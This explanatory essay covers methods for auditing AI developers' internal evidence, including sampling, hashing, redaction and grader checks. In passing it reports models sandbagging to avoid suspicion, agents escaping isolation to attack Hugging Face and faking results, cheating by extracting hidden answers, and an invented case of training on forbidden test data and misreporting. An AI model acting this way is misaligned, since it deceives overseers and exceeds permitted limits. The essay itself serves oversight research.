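If the company holds the individual answers, publishing only totals protects staff from journalists and rivals but not from the company. Totals can also reveal individual answers. If a team of 16 reports three worried members in June, and a team of 15 reports two in July after one person leaves, colleagues can guess that the leaver was worried. The developer can avoid this by merging small teams and not publishing a new total after every departure.

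Delaying publication helps only a little. Fed members changed how they spoke even though transcripts were published only after five years, and five-year-old answers about an AI model would interest mainly historians. A delay of a few months would at least keep the answers from becoming news on launch day. Old records can still be valuable to researchers. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) uses a new dataset built from Fed transcripts of 1966 to 1990, when members did not expect publication. A developer could collect such records now only by misleading its staff about who would read them.

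Randomised response protects people even from whoever runs the survey. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced the idea in 1965. In a later version, each employee flips a coin in private, then answers "yes" regardless of what they think if it lands heads, and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether it came from the coin.

Suppose 40 staff answer the question "Do you think this model is over the threshold?" in this way, and 24 of them, or 60%, say yes. If $\pi$ is the share who really think so, the expected share of yes answers is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\pi$. Solving for $\pi$ gives the estimate and its standard error:

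$$\hat\pi = 2(0.60)-1 = 0.20, \qquad \text{SE} = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{40}} \approx 0.155$$

If the 40 staff had answered a direct question honestly and 20% had said yes, the standard error would have been $\sqrt{0.20\times0.80/40}$, or about 0.063. With the coin, the 95% interval around the same 20% estimate runs from zero to about 50%, so the company could not tell whether nobody was worried or half the staff were. The coin multiplies the variance by six, which means it would take 240 people to match the precision of 40 direct answers.

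In return, each person gets partial privacy. A third of those who say "yes" believe the model is over the threshold, compared with a fifth of all staff, so a "yes" raises suspicion only a little. A "no" still reveals for certain that the person doesn't believe this, which matters less if "yes" is the answer people are afraid to give.

Asking staff directly is better than using the randomised method unless fear badly distorts the answers. Suppose 20% of the 40 staff believe the model is over the threshold, but three-quarters of them are too afraid to say so when asked directly, so only 5% do. The direct result is then 15 points too low on average, and its typical error is about the same as the randomised method's. If a smaller share stay silent, asking directly is more accurate despite the bias.

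The comparison also assumes that everyone answers as the coin toss requires, but some people may not. An employee who gets heads and believes the model is safe has to give an answer that looks like an accusation. If 4 of the 20 people who get heads refuse to say yes, the yes answers fall from 24 to 20 and the estimate drops from 20% to zero. Leslie John and colleagues (2018) found in experiments that randomised response can produce fewer admissions than a direct question, partly because people worry about how others will interpret a forced answer.

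A large developer could still use the method across the whole company. With 130 respondents, the number who answered Anthropic's productivity poll, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points. For a team of 40, it would be better to have an outsider ask the question directly, follow up where needed, and then delete the respondents' names.

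## Choosing transcripts so that the developer cannot cherry-pick

With surveys and forecasts, outsiders learn only what staff choose to report. A transcript shows them some of what the staff saw: the prompts, the model's replies and actions and, where the developer kept it, the model's written reasoning. But a large developer accumulates far more transcripts than anyone could read, so somebody has to choose which ones to share. That selection can give a false picture even if every transcript is genuine.

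### Three failures from Anthropic's files

Anthropic published three excerpts in April to support its officer's judgment of Mythos Preview. The first is the tutorial with four factual errors. The model made up a function, and it reported that a training run had finished because it mistook the target for the progress so far.

In the second, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes and gave an elaborate explanation for why the code seemed to assume otherwise. It then reversed itself, relying on a rule it remembered from outdated documentation. The user told it to run a test, and a quick one showed that the API does accept them. In the third, the model had finished speeding up a program but ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code in the hope of a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although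 it had noted a stable median of about 7.58.

With Claude's help, Anthropic searched its internal reports of problems with Claude and picked these cases because they were representative of broader issues and easy to share.

A search like that would turn up failures in any model. If staff ran 100,000 sessions and the model did well in 99% of them, Anthropic would still have 1,000 failures to choose from. The chance of finding three good examples of failure is close to 100% whether or not the model could replace a researcher, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The excerpts prove that the model sometimes fails in these ways, but not that it cannot do the job, which depends on how often it succeeds at the job's tasks. Problem reports leave out successes and unnoticed failures. Requiring cases to be easy to share also favours short sessions with little confidential content, whereas a senior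 researcher's work is mostly long and confidential.

The excerpts convey the officer's intuition well. A reader who sees the model rerun the same code 160 times understands what staff mean by poor scientific judgment. But to give evidence of how often this happens, the developer has to give up control over which sessions the reader sees.

### Two samples of a thousand

Anthropic had already drawn a random sample for another purpose, to check whether Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. For the model's system card in February, it drew 1,000 transcripts of those tests at random from four versions: two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and separately for anything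 unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses wherever the sandbagging score was above zero or the concern score was at least 3 out of 10, and found no explicit sandbagging.

If the grader were perfect, finding 0 cases in 1,000 transcripts would put the 95% upper bound at 0.3% of such transcripts. But Anthropic did not report how many transcripts the grader flagged, or whether anyone read a sample of the ones it passed, so outsiders cannot tell how much it missed. Anthropic acknowledges that this check could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never stated its intention.

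For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again assembled 1,000 transcripts: all 403 from the final model's non-biological tests, and 597 drawn at random from the biological tests of a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts. A researcher reviewed these and judged that one showed genuine sandbagging-related behaviour. The model had found the correct answers to a forecasting task and used them to cheat, but chose a less accurate submission to look less suspicious.

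In February, a sandbagging score of 1 or a concern score of 3 led to human review, but in April it did not. The new rule may have suited the new grader better, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic chose it before or after seeing the scores. The choice of grader also matters, because in three of four variants of a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably more lenient towards transcripts it believed a Claude model had written. A developer should therefore fix the review rule before grading starts and have people, or another company's model, reread some of the transcripts that the grader passed.

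Both samples came from tests, and a model may behave differently in real use. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. A team also spent 24 hours looking for dangerous behaviour before staff could use the model widely, but missed the most concerning kinds, which emerged only later, as staff used the model under monitoring. To learn about those, outsiders need a sample of real internal sessions.

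### Making the list

The first step is to draw up a sampling frame, the complete list of items that could be sampled. The earlier claim was that users had to correct a factual error in at least a third of March's longer research sessions. The frame for that claim is a list of all March research sessions of more than 20 turns, with the model version, team, start time and length of each. Before looking at any content, the developer has to decide what counts as research, whether a conversation that resumes the next morning is one session or two, and how to treat copies of the model that the model itself started.

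A developer can most easily evade the procedure by narrowing the sampling frame (the set of sessions from which transcripts are drawn), because each exclusion can seem reasonable. It might leave out sessions that crashed, ran unattended overnight, or used experimental tools. Together, these exclusions could remove most of the sessions in which the model had the freedom to do something impressive or dangerous. The developer should publish every exclusion with the number of sessions it removed.

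Sessions can also be missing because nobody logged them. An auditor can check for this by comparing the list with records that other people keep for other purposes, such as billing or compute logs. If the company's servers generated 10 billion tokens (fragments of words) for research staff in March and the listed sessions contain 9.2 billion, the developer has to explain the missing 8%. Financial auditors check that each shipping document has a ledger entry, to find omitted sales, and that each ledger entry has a shipping document, to find invented ones. A listed session with no matching use of computing power would likewise be suspect.

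An investigation in August 2026 shows how much a list can miss. In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test on thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion and gave outside investigators the roughly 285 transcripts it found. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators checked whether that set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript in the set. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of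 the relevant activity.

OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates of the first set, chosen by a simple search for the board's location. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. The fuller set changed the findings, for instance by showing that agents had successfully faked the results of some of their own commands. Even a complete list can therefore include transcripts that are partly false. METR does not suggest that OpenAI meant to mislead with the smaller set, and praises its willingness to share more.

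Both the search and the sampled messages started from the same board, so the second check would have missed agents that communicated only through other channels. METR's scans suggested that those channels carried a small minority of the traffic. An auditor would do better to use a record from an unrelated system, such as the log of which machines were running.

Gaps in the list limit what any sample can establish. If 5% of sessions are missing, even finding no instances of a behaviour in the rest cannot show that it occurs in fewer than 5% of all sessions, because the missing ones might all contain it. That is unlikely if the sessions were lost to a disk failure, but much more plausible if someone, or the model, had a reason to avoid logging them.

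### Fixing the list before the draw

Once the list is complete, the developer publishes a commitment to it, so that nobody can change it later without being noticed. The developer makes this commitment with a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing a single comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer can publish the fingerprint and keep the list secret. An auditor who later receives the list can compute its fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one.

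An auditor needs the whole list to check a single fingerprint of it, but a Merkle tree lets the auditor check that one transcript was on the list without seeing the others. The developer hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes as the root. A list of a million transcripts takes 20 rounds. To prove that a transcript was on the list, the developer hands over the transcript and the 20 hashes needed to recompute the root from it, one for each round. The auditor repeats the 20 steps and compares the result with the published root. The developer should add a random string to each transcript before hashing it, so that someone who guesses the contents of a short session can't use the hash to confirm the guess. Public logs of websites' security certificates use the same structure.

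A commitment does not protect against edits made before the developer published it. If the developer hashes each transcript as the session ends and publishes a new root every day, it has little time to tamper with them. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger safeguard for AI training. Chips would save occasional snapshots, which inspectors would compare with the developer's account of the training run. Chips that recorded everyday use in a similar way would give auditors a log that the developer could not easily edit, but this would require changes to the chips' built-in software.

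### Drawing the sample in public

A developer that generates its own random numbers can keep drawing samples until it gets one it likes. If something worrying happens in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, a random sample of 1,000 sessions misses it 37% of the time. If the developer privately draws five such samples, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one without the behaviour, and it can truthfully describe that one as random.

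Election officials have solved this problem with risk-limiting audits, in which they check randomly chosen paper ballots by hand. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting the result. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017. Its counties submit their lists of ballots before officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce the number that determines which ballots they will check. The lists must come first because someone who already knew the number could arrange a list so that awkward ballots were never drawn.

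An AI developer could use dice too, or a public source such as the random number that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every minute. The developer would announce, when publishing its commitment, that it will use the number issued at noon two days later. It would also release the program that converts this number into positions on the list, so that anyone could rerun it. The remaining loophole is that the developer could commit to several slightly different lists and reveal only the one that gave the best sample. Numbering the commitments in a public register closes this loophole if the developer must account for every entry.

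### Accounting for every item

For each transcript drawn, the developer then reports whether it released it, released it with redactions, withheld it for a stated reason or could not find it. The developer must not replace a sensitive session with another, because that would again let it choose the transcripts.

Withheld transcripts can matter more than all those the developer shows. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 sessions and withholds 60, and the model doesn't try to get around a restriction in any of the other 940. The true rate is probably below about 0.3% if the 60 are like the rest, but it is around 6% if they all contain the behaviour. When election auditors cannot find a ballot they have drawn, they can assume the worst and treat it as evidence against the reported winner. An AI developer will rarely accept that assumption, but it can let an auditor read the 60 transcripts under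 a non-disclosure agreement and publish how many contain the behaviour.

Staff can also keep sessions out of the sample by changing how they work. If they know March's research sessions will be sampled, some will use a personal account for an embarrassing experiment or wait until April. Others will word their prompts more carefully, as the Fed's committee members did with their prepared remarks. A developer can reduce this by sampling a period that is already over. It can also announce a permanent policy under which any session might be sampled, at a rate low enough that nobody thinks about it from day to day. Staff should know about the policy, since the transcripts contain their words as well as the model's. A sharp fall in use of the model during the sampled month will be visible in the compute logs.

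### How many transcripts are enough

The number of transcripts needed depends on the claim. For the claim about factual errors, 200 sessions could be enough. If users corrected an error in 40 of them (20%), the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 26%, which would be strong evidence against the claim of "at least a third". If they did so in 60 (30%), the interval would run from about 24% to 37%, which includes a third, so testing the claim would take more sessions.

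Election audits work the same way. If the reported winner of a two-candidate race has a 10-point lead, the result can be wrong only if the count misread at least 5% of the ballots. In that case, a random sample of 59 ballots has a 95% chance of including at least one misread ballot. With a 1-point lead, officials would need to sample 598 ballots for the same chance. Real audits need somewhat larger samples because they allow for harmless discrepancies, but the total number of ballots cast barely affects the sample size.

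Dangerous behaviour by a model may be so rare that looking for it is like auditing an election decided by a tiny fraction of a point. If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of sessions, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one case is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 sessions, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has a 9.5% chance ($1-0.9999^{1000}$) of containing at least one case.

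| Share of sessions with the behaviour | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes a case | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% | about 1.5 million |

The last two rows are realistic. During internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated monitoring found attempts to circumvent restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model), or 1 in 10,000. For clearly dishonest behaviour, such as planting a vulnerability in software then claiming to have discovered it, the rate was less than 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. These rates are per completion. If a session contains 50 completions and the cases are scattered at random, a rate of 1 in 10,000 completions means about 1 in 200 sessions contains a case, and a sample of 1,000 sessions would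 almost certainly include one. Developers should therefore state whether their rates are per completion or per session.

The table also assumes that the reader recognises every case. A reader who notices only half of them needs twice as many transcripts. Reading transcripts of 30,000 sessions at 20 minutes each would take one person more than five years, so AI models have to do most of the reading, despite their weaknesses. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. Their AI assistants overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one early chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

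### Looking where trouble is likeliest

A developer can learn more from the same number of transcripts by dividing the list into groups and drawing at random within each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose the model could change the company's systems without asking permission in 2,000 of 100,000 sessions, misused this access in 20 of those 2,000, and did nothing similar in the other 98,000. A plain random sample of 1,000 sessions has an 18% chance of including at least one case of misuse. Drawing 500 from the 2,000 and 500 from the other 98,000 raises the chance above 99%.

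The developer then has to weight the results. If it finds five cases among the 500 high-access sessions, the best estimate is 1% of that group, or 20 sessions in 100,000. Reporting "five in 1,000" would overstate the overall rate by a factor of 25. Anthropic's April sample needs the same care. The grader flagged 2% of the transcripts overall, but about 5% of the 403 non-biological ones and none of the other 597.

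Sampling should favor long sessions, because a session that runs for days offers far more opportunities for trouble than a five-minute question. Financial auditors often give every dollar, rather than every invoice, an equal chance of selection, so large invoices come up more often. Reviewers can do the same with transcripts by giving every token an equal chance. They should then read the whole session containing each selected token. One of the April flags arose because the grader had seen only part of a long transcript and mistook the work for an incomplete submission.

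The developer can target risk still more narrowly by taking only the sessions that a monitor or keyword search has flagged. Finding cases of a known problem this way takes by far the least work, but it finds only what the search can recognise. OpenAI's first 285 transcripts were a targeted sample, and they contained less than a third of the activity. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a project that will have the same limitation. Under an agreement that OpenAI signed in November 2026, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will assess several claims, including that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Its access will include OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. One flagged session could refute that claim, but finding only harmless sessions would not establish it, because the monitors may have missed an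 attempt.

Reviewers can estimate how many cases a monitor misses by reading a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag. Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of a million sessions, and reviewers confirm 200 cases of some behaviour. They then read 3,000 of the remaining 998,000, chosen at random, and find one more. The best estimate is about 330 missed cases, well over half of the total, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 1,850. Even if the reviewers had found none, the monitor could have missed up to about 1,000. A developer that reports the 200 confirmed cases should also report the interval for missed cases.

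## Redacting transcripts and interpreting what remains

Even an honestly drawn sample can mislead outsiders if the developer deletes the wrong things before releasing it. Some deletion is unavoidable, because an internal session may contain a training method that rivals could copy, the names of staff and customers, or working instructions for an attack. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

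### How cuts change meaning

Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report, and METR read both. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), compares them. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

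The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A developer can also redact the reasoning behind a conclusion and leave the conclusion in. METR's November report found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers had particular reason to want that analysis, because METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

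### A redaction procedure

1. Fix the categories before drawing the sample. For the November report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Under a separate arrangement that gives six METR researchers employee-level access, it can request removals only in narrow categories. They include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Narrow categories make it harder to cut something merely because it is embarrassing.

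2. Give every cut a reason code and a length in words. Three codes cover most cases: T for trade secrets, P for personal data and H for hazardous detail. Whoever makes the cuts should have no stake in the claim that the transcripts are meant to test, and should remove as few words as will protect the secret.

3. Replace each deleted passage with text that keeps its logical role. METR's report refers to unreleased Anthropic models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and gives the months in which their training finished, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes. Readers can follow the trend from one model to the next without learning the internal codenames. People need consistent labels too, so that a reader can tell whether the engineer who doubted a result is the one who later accepted it.

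4. Publish the totals: how many transcripts the developer withheld, and how many cuts and words fall under each code. The totals should include anything the developer never handed over. METR says that Anthropic did not provide relevant information in a small number of cases because it was too sensitive, and a count of blacked-out lines would miss those cases.

5. Have an outside reader compare the two versions. This person signs a non-disclosure agreement, reads both, and records whether the cuts would change the answer to any question that the transcripts are supposed to settle.

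METR set a precedent for the fifth step by keeping the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted material. In such cases, reason codes will be vague, and outsiders will have to rely more on the reader who saw both versions.

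### One transcript, two redactions

The invented excerpt below describes part of a research session. The first column gives the original events, and the other two give possible public versions.

| Original | Version that keeps the evidence | Version that destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya Nair asks the model to test Harrow, a new way of filtering training data, and forbids it to train on the test questions. | [Engineer A: P] asks the model to test [a data-filtering method: T] and forbids it to train on the test questions. | [Redacted] asks the model to test [redacted]. |
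| The model runs the experiment and reports a gain of 3.1 points. | The model runs the experiment and reports a gain of [over ten times the final figure: T]. | The model runs the experiment and reports [redacted]. |
| Nair doubts this and tells the model to look for test questions in the training data. | [Engineer A] doubts this and tells the model to look for test questions in the training data. | [Redacted] |
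| The model finds 412 of them, which it had copied from the Kestrel folder. | The model finds [several hundred: T] of them, which it had copied from [an internal folder: T]. | [Redacted] |
| The model removes them, repeats the experiment and reports a gain of 0.2 points. | The model removes them, repeats the experiment and reports a gain of [under 1 point: T]. | The model repeats the experiment and reports a gain. |

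Both public versions conceal the engineer, the method and the folder. The middle column still shows that the model broke an instruction, reported a false result and corrected it only after a person became suspicious, but a reader of the right-hand column would think the model had tested an idea and found that it worked. The developer could defend every cut, since test questions and internal folders are confidential.

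Cuts like these can change a statistical result. One claim about Mythos Preview was that users had to correct a factual error in at least a third of longer research sessions. If 60 of 200 sampled sessions contain a correction, the claim could still be true. If redaction hides 20 of those corrections, readers will count 40 and reject it. The cuts would hurt the developer here, because it was arguing that the model is unreliable, but similar cuts would help it defend a claim that the model always follows instructions. When the developer has to remove a passage that readers need to score a transcript, it should label the transcript unscorable. Otherwise readers will count it as a session in which nothing went wrong.

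### What insiders see in a transcript

An outsider with the full text still sees less in it than the person who was there. Nair was suspicious of a 3.1-point gain because she knew that changes to data filtering usually bring a few tenths of a point. An outsider who didn't know that might have accepted the result.

In staff interviews from Anthropic (2025), a security engineer called one of Claude's proposed solutions "really smart in the dangerous way". It resembled the work of a gifted beginner, and only someone experienced could have recognised the problem. Knowledge of the codebase and of earlier models also matters. Without it, a reader may be impressed by a repair that copies one a colleague made last year, or alarmed by a mistake that every model since 2024 has made.

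A developer can supply some of this context by asking the user to attach a short note to each sampled transcript, saying how long the task would have taken without AI, what the user knew that the model did not, and whether anyone used the result. The note is testimony, but it concerns a single event, and colleagues who know the code can dispute it.

Context notes won't settle every disagreement about what a transcript means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. She points out that researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether more powerful AI systems would work against human control. That is a good reason to publish redacted transcripts even when an approved reader has seen the originals, because other researchers need more than that reader's verdict to argue about the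 interpretation.

### Rubrics and double reading

Without a rubric, or written scoring rule, two people reading the same transcript may answer different questions. For the claim about factual errors, the rubric might count a correction only if the user identified a specific false statement and later evidence in the session showed the user was right. This would exclude typing errors and changes of preference. The developer should test the rubric on a few practice transcripts and finalize it before anyone reads the sample.

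Insiders can put some of their knowledge into the rubric. OpenAI did something similar for PaperBench, a test in which AI models try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which divide the work into more than 8,000 small outcomes, about 400 per paper. A grader with much less expertise can check many of these outcomes individually. Scale's *OpenAI's PaperBench* notes that writing the rubrics was labour-intensive and would be hard to scale up.

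Double reading shows whether a rubric works. Two people score the same transcripts separately, and the developer reports how often they agree. Suppose two readers look for corrections in 100 transcripts:

| | Reader B: correction | Reader B: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: correction** | 20 | 10 |
| **Reader A: none** | 5 | 65 |

They agree on 85 transcripts, but they would have agreed on many by luck. Reader A finds corrections in 30% of transcripts and Reader B in 25%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "correction" 7.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.25) and both would say "none" 52.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.75), for a total of 60%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

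$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}=\frac{0.85-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.625$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values above 0.6 substantial, though that cut-off is only a convention.

Kappa is most useful when the behaviour is rare. If each reader flags two transcripts out of 100 and they never flag the same one, they agree on 96% of transcripts. They would be expected to agree on 96.08% by chance, so kappa is about −0.02. A developer that reported only the 96% would hide that its readers never flagged the same transcript.

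Two outsiders can agree perfectly and both be wrong, so a developer should also have an insider score some of the transcripts. If the outsiders have a kappa of 0.8 with each other but only 0.4 with the insider, either the outsiders are missing something or the insider is reading the transcripts in the company's favor. The outsiders can usually find out which by going through the disagreements with the insider and asking them to point to the evidence.

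### Summaries of 200,000 transcripts

Nobody could redact hundreds of thousands of sessions by hand, so developers sometimes publish statistics that a model has extracted from them. In a privacy-preserving system, a model reads and labels each transcript, and people see only totals or descriptions of large groups.

In 2025, Anthropic used its own privacy-preserving tool to study 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its programming assistant. The analysis rated the complexity of each task from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for expert work that would take a person weeks or months. The average rose from 3.2 in February to 3.8 in August. Tasks averaging 3.2 included fixing Python module import errors, and those averaging 3.8 included building and optimising caching systems.

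An outsider can't tell from these averages what changed. If 80% of sessions scored 3 and 20% scored 4 in February, and those shares later swapped, the average would rise from 3.2 to 3.8. It would rise by the same amount if the share of sessions scoring 5 went from 10% to 40% and all the others scored 3. In the second case, staff would be giving Claude months-long expert tasks in two sessions out of five. Publishing the share of sessions at each score would have let outsiders distinguish the two cases without exposing any transcript.

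Other results depended less on a rater's judgment. Claude's longest run of actions without human input grew from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anyone with the logs could check these counts. Anthropic suggests that Claude needed less oversight, which is plausible, but people may also have been checking its work less closely.

Anthropic cautions that its sampling method shows only relative changes. For example, the share of sessions spent implementing new features rose from 14% to 37%, but that doesn't show how much more feature work staff did. Readers also don't know how reliable the complexity ratings were, because Anthropic reported no comparison with human ratings.

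### Claude's rating of Claude's share of research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

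Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3 itself. METR's November findings are broadly consistent with this. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing fully autonomously.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. One risk is that a Claude model may overrate work by another Claude, as one of Anthropic's graders did when it was lenient towards transcripts it attributed to Claude. Claude may also have written some of the records. If an agent writes in its summary that it "designed and ran" an experiment,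 a rater who sees only the summary can't know whether an engineer told it which experiment to run, and the difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on that kind of detail.

A change of rater could also produce a spurious trend. If a newer model rated the August records and was more likely to call work AI-led, the share would rise even if nothing else had changed. Anthropic can rule this out by having one model rate both months' records, in random order and with the dates removed.

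### Checking a subsample

To check the index, an outsider could draw 150 pieces of August work that the model rated as led by Claude and 150 that it did not. Two people who haven't seen the ratings would score each piece from the underlying records and, where those are unclear, interview the staff involved. Suppose they agree that Claude led 105 of the first 150 (70%) but think it also led 3 of the others (2%). The corrected share is

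$$0.26\times0.70+0.74\times0.02\approx 0.20,$$

with a 95% interval from about 17% to 22%. The headline would fall from 26% to 20%, and most of the increase since February would survive.

The outsider should repeat the check on the February records. If the model missed the same 2% of other work in February, the true share that month could have been nearly 3% instead of under 1%. Much of this material is confidential, so an auditor with internal access would probably have to do the check. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

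Research on model graders supports making such checks. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts matched one another. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 chose inconsistently in about a third of cases. Current models read much better than GPT-4 did, so those rates are out of date, but anyone can still run the swap test on a new grader. Choosing the better of two short answers is also far easier than working out from Slack messages who directed a month of research.

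People now do little of this reading themselves, as Anthropic's monitoring shows. Its offline system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Since the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, it must process 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see roughly one transcript in every one to two million by this route, selected by models.

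### Work that never reaches the log

A good transcript preserves what the model did, in order and in context, which a survey answer does not. For example, if a model copied test questions, outsiders can see how it did so and how long it took someone to notice.

Outsiders who read the transcripts still lack the experience of someone who has worked with the model for months. Reading 200 sessions in a week gives an outsider a decent estimate of how often the model makes factual errors, but not which errors staff have already tried and failed to fix, or how the model responds when the same engineer changes her approach for the tenth time. The log also ends with the session, so it omits what happens later. An engineer may discover the next day that the code was useless and delete it. Developers can recover some of this information by linking each transcript to later records, such as whether the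 team adopted the code and whether it reversed the change within a month.

Work that staff never give to the model leaves no transcript. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, people consistently said they handled high-level thinking themselves, along with design decisions that required organisational context or "taste". One engineer did not bother to use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. Another knew his team's code so well that explaining it to Claude would have taken longer than doing the job. More than half of the engineers surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

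Those boundaries have moved a long way since 2025, but people still tend to delegate what they expect the model to do well. A random sample of sessions will make the model look closer to replacing a researcher than it is, because the sample leaves out the parts of the job that nobody trusted the model with. To find out how the model would handle those parts, someone has to assign them to it deliberately.

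## Registering internal evaluations before they are run

A developer has to design a test to see how a model handles work that staff would not normally give it. It must choose the assignments, the tools, the number of attempts and how to score partial success. If it makes these choices after seeing the results, it can reach a reassuring conclusion without falsifying anything. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this by fixing the choices before the test is run.

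### One model, three time horizons

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. METR (2026) set out to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had tested using the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

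| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Remove from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task honestly, while counting the run as a success credits the model with a skill it hasn't shown. Removing these runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

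Suppose a developer has set a danger threshold at 40 hours, or one working week. Sol's estimate is below the threshold if cheating runs count as failures and above it otherwise, so a developer that could choose the rule afterwards could decide which side the model fell on. METR had less freedom because its standard method already counted cheating as failure. But having a rule in advance did not make 11.3 hours a good estimate. A registration should therefore also state when a result is too fragile to use and what the developer will do in that case. For example, it could treat a result as too fragile if different ways of counting cheating put the estimate on opposite sides of the threshold.

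### Ten chances to clear a model

One earlier claim about Mythos Preview was that it would complete at most 4 of 20 loosely specified research assignments. A model that can do 40% of such assignments has about a 5% chance of completing four or fewer, while a model that can do only 10% has a 96% chance. The test separates these two models well, but a model that can do 25% of the assignments would also complete four or fewer about 41% of the time.

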